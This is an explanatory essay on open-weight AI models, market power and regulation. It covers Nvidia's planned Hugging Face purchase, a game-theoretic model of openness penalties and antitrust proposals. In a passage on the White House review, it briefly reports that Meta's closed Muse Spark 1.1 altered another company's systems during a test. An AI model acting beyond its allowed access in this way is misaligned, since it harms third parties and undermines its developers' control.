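A large firm can profit from giving models away if it sells something their users need. People who download open models have to run them on some computer, usually one with Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2026) explains. Nvidia also agreed a $6 billion deal with the start-up Poolside in August to support open AI in the United States, according to Pragya, in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

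Nvidia also has a defensive reason to support open models. Shivam's *AI in 2026* says that Google reported nearly 100 customers for its own AI chips in November, and that Microsoft's Maia 200 chip was handling work for its Copilot assistant by October. If a few large companies that design their own chips ran most of the world's models, Nvidia would have fewer independent buyers. Open models help create thousands of smaller buyers.

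A firm can also release a model openly and then close its successors once people depend on it. Venzke notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, has warned companies against using temporary or partial openness to consolidate power. Meta moved from downloadable Llama models to paid access for Muse Ember, though this doesn't prove that Meta planned the change when it released Llama.

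### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and will not require users to have Nvidia's chips. The deal had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

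Nvidia could still favour itself without breaking the promise. It could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips, as commentators quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out. Users could choose other chips, but most would probably accept the fastest option. Rival chipmakers, which use the site to test and distribute their own tools, might also become less willing to rely on it.

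Owning Hugging Face would also let Nvidia see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Nvidia could use this information to plan chips and investments before its competitors noticed a trend. Nvidia says it already contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, so it would be competing with other contributors on a site it owned.

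The US Justice Department has asked whether owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels through which AI models reach users, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A longer-running investigation into Nvidia's conduct has not led to a lawsuit. In 2024, officials were already looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers that also used other companies' chips.

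Open weights limit what Nvidia could do with Hugging Face. It could not take back models that people had already downloaded, and where licences allow copying, other sites could host the same files. But the site's 18 million users would not move easily, because the developers who publish there attract users, who in turn attract more developers.

Regulators could approve the purchase on conditions, such as equal technical support for rival chips and a ban on sharing usage data with Nvidia's sales staff. Legally binding conditions would survive a change of management. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of open models, left his post on 12 November, developers worried that the company's policy might change. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, but a promise that depends on one executive is weak protection for a site that so many companies use.

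### When a rule makes a developer more open

Governments can try to change these incentives by giving legal advantages to open models, as the EU does. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out when such advantages would change a developer's decision about open release.

The game has two players, the developer of a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum level of openness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty for falling below it. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of meeting duties that open models are exempt from. The players bargain over how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it.

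Being more open makes improvement cheaper for the specialist, but it costs the developer revenue and the work of documenting and releasing the model. In return, the developer gains reputation and saves on hosting. It prefers meeting the threshold to staying closed when

p > θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here p is the penalty and θ is the threshold. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist's work and α₁ after it, and performance also stands for revenue. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ, its gain in reputation is ε, and its hosting cost is c.

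Suppose the specialist adds nothing, so performance is 100 both before and after the specialist's work. The developer's share is 90%, its hosting cost is 5% and its reputational gain is 10%. A closed model then earns the developer 85 before any penalty. Each 0.1 increase in openness costs it 9 in revenue and 10 in extra work, but adds 1 in reputation and saves 0.5 in hosting, for a net loss of 17.5.

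| Openness required | Profit if the developer complies | Choice with a penalty of 50 | Choice with a penalty of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | Complies | Complies |
| 0.4 | 15 | Stays closed and earns 35 | Complies |
| 0.6 | −20 | Stays closed and earns 35 | Withdraws the model |

If the threshold is demanding but the penalty is small, the developer pays the penalty, the regulator spends money on enforcement, and nobody gets a more open model. If both are too high, customers lose the model.

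The effect of a successful rule depends on how good the model is to begin with. With a weak model, both the developer and the specialist can gain, because the specialist's improvements add enough revenue to compensate the developer. With a strong model, the rule mainly transfers money from the developer to specialists. That may still be worthwhile if the aim is to spread power, but the developer has more reason to resist. In the formula, a model that performs twice as well needs a penalty twice as large. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting penalties to the model, so that the developers of the best models can't treat a fine as a business expense.

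The EU's exemption for open models is unlikely to lead developers to release frontier models openly. Preparing the documents that open developers can skip costs little compared with the revenue from a leading closed model, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

The model reduces openness to one number and leaves out both the dangers of publishing weights and competition between developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights partly to win customers from American companies, without any penalty forcing them to. The exact results therefore matter less than the relation between the threshold and the penalty.

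### Whether rules protect the largest firms

Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the concern that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Chatham House raised a similar objection to licences for AI developers in 2024.

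The objection has little force against the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company just above the threshold and 0.01% from one with $50 billion. The difference is unlikely to drive the smaller company out of the market. A start-up below the threshold mainly has to publish a short report and notify the state of serious incidents.

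Requiring approval before release is more worrying than requiring paperwork, because a delay can hurt a newcomer far more. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. Critics of the Act also object that a regulator could later change these thresholds. Thezvi replies that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. Congress could answer part of the objection by writing the thresholds into the law and letting officials raise them but not lower them. But officials then could not apply the scheme to a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

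Exempting open models altogether would be a poor way to protect small firms. The White House's voluntary review covers only closed state-of-the-art models, Tech Brew reports. Tech Policy Press objects that Meta could avoid the review for Muse Spark 1.2 by publishing its weights, even though the closed Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a test. An exemption based on size would help start-ups without helping Meta, one of the largest companies in the industry.

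Large firms can also shape rules by helping to write them. The six signatories of the White House Accord, for example, met officials to set its deadlines. AI Central's newsletter points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. The company can do this without bad faith, by proposing tests it already knows how to pass.

Open weights give more companies a stake in AI policy. In July, 179 start-ups asked the White House to preserve access to foreign open models, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. They would have had less access to defend if every strong model were closed. But Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led the larger campaign that followed two days later, so the main effect may have been to balance one group of powerful firms against another.

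Disclosure can also weaken the firms' influence. If developers have to publish their test methods and results, independent scientists can say whether a proposed standard favours one company. Officials who depend on the companies for all their technical advice would find that hard to judge.

### Antitrust protection in return for open models

The Manhattan Institute scholars Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that Congress grant American laboratories protection from antitrust law only if they agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want this protection so they can cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models. American companies now publish weights when they choose to, which makes it difficult for others to plan around the releases.

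*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such an agreement as a plan to restrict output, and that existing laws on joint research give only partial protection. Sharing information about stolen weights is much less likely to harm customers than agreeing when to release new models, so a narrow exemption for security would be easier to justify than one that also covered the pace of development.

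The proposal could reduce market power, because several hosts would be able to sell each American release and customers who distrust Chinese models would have regular alternatives. It would do little about control of the most capable systems, since it is meant to widen competition below the frontier. It might even strengthen the leading firms' position at the frontier and their influence with officials by letting them cooperate.

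Since the exchange is voluntary, it would also attract the wrong companies. Nvidia, which already publishes models, would give up little and gain legal protection. Anthropic would accept only if the protection were worth more than the sales it would lose. The exchange has the same structure as Qiu and colleagues' game, with the loss of antitrust protection as the penalty for staying closed. Congress could improve it by requiring each company to release more than it otherwise would, but officials would have to guess how much the company would have released anyway.

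It is hard to decide how capable the released model must be. A release no better than the best Chinese open model would add little risk, but it would give customers little reason to switch. A much better one would attract customers but also help attackers. The paper acknowledges that the range between the two is narrow. Laboratories also hold back older models partly because they fear distillation, and publishing weights would make their models easier to copy.

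The schedule could conflict with the risk tests. A laboratory may lose little by failing a test if it keeps its protection afterward, but it has a strong reason to influence the evaluator if failing means losing that protection. When a model fails, the law could require the laboratory to publish a weaker model that passes. This would keep the obligation to publish in place without forcing a dangerous release.

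A less ambitious proposal, *Position* (2025), would require large laboratories to release small "analog" models, trained similarly to their largest models and distilled from them. Researchers could use these to study safety without access to the full model. Small models would be cheaper to examine and probably less dangerous, but they would do much less to lower the prices of frontier models.

### Alternatives and information

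Disclosure can't give a customer another supplier. A hospital may learn from a report that its AI provider has broken a safety promise, but if no other model will do the job, it has to keep paying that provider. If the model's weights were open, the hospital could switch to another host or run the model itself, even if no regulator was willing to act against the provider.

Open weights reveal little about who owns the computing power, who gets early access to a new model or what a company does with models it never releases. Legislators can require companies to disclose all of this. California already receives summaries of any assessments large developers make of the risks from using their models internally. But state disclosure laws deal with safety and do not require developers to report exclusive contracts or investments in one another. If legislators want to limit the power of a few firms,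 they could require developers to add this information to their existing reports and have it shared with competition authorities, which can block a merger or go to court over an exclusive contract.
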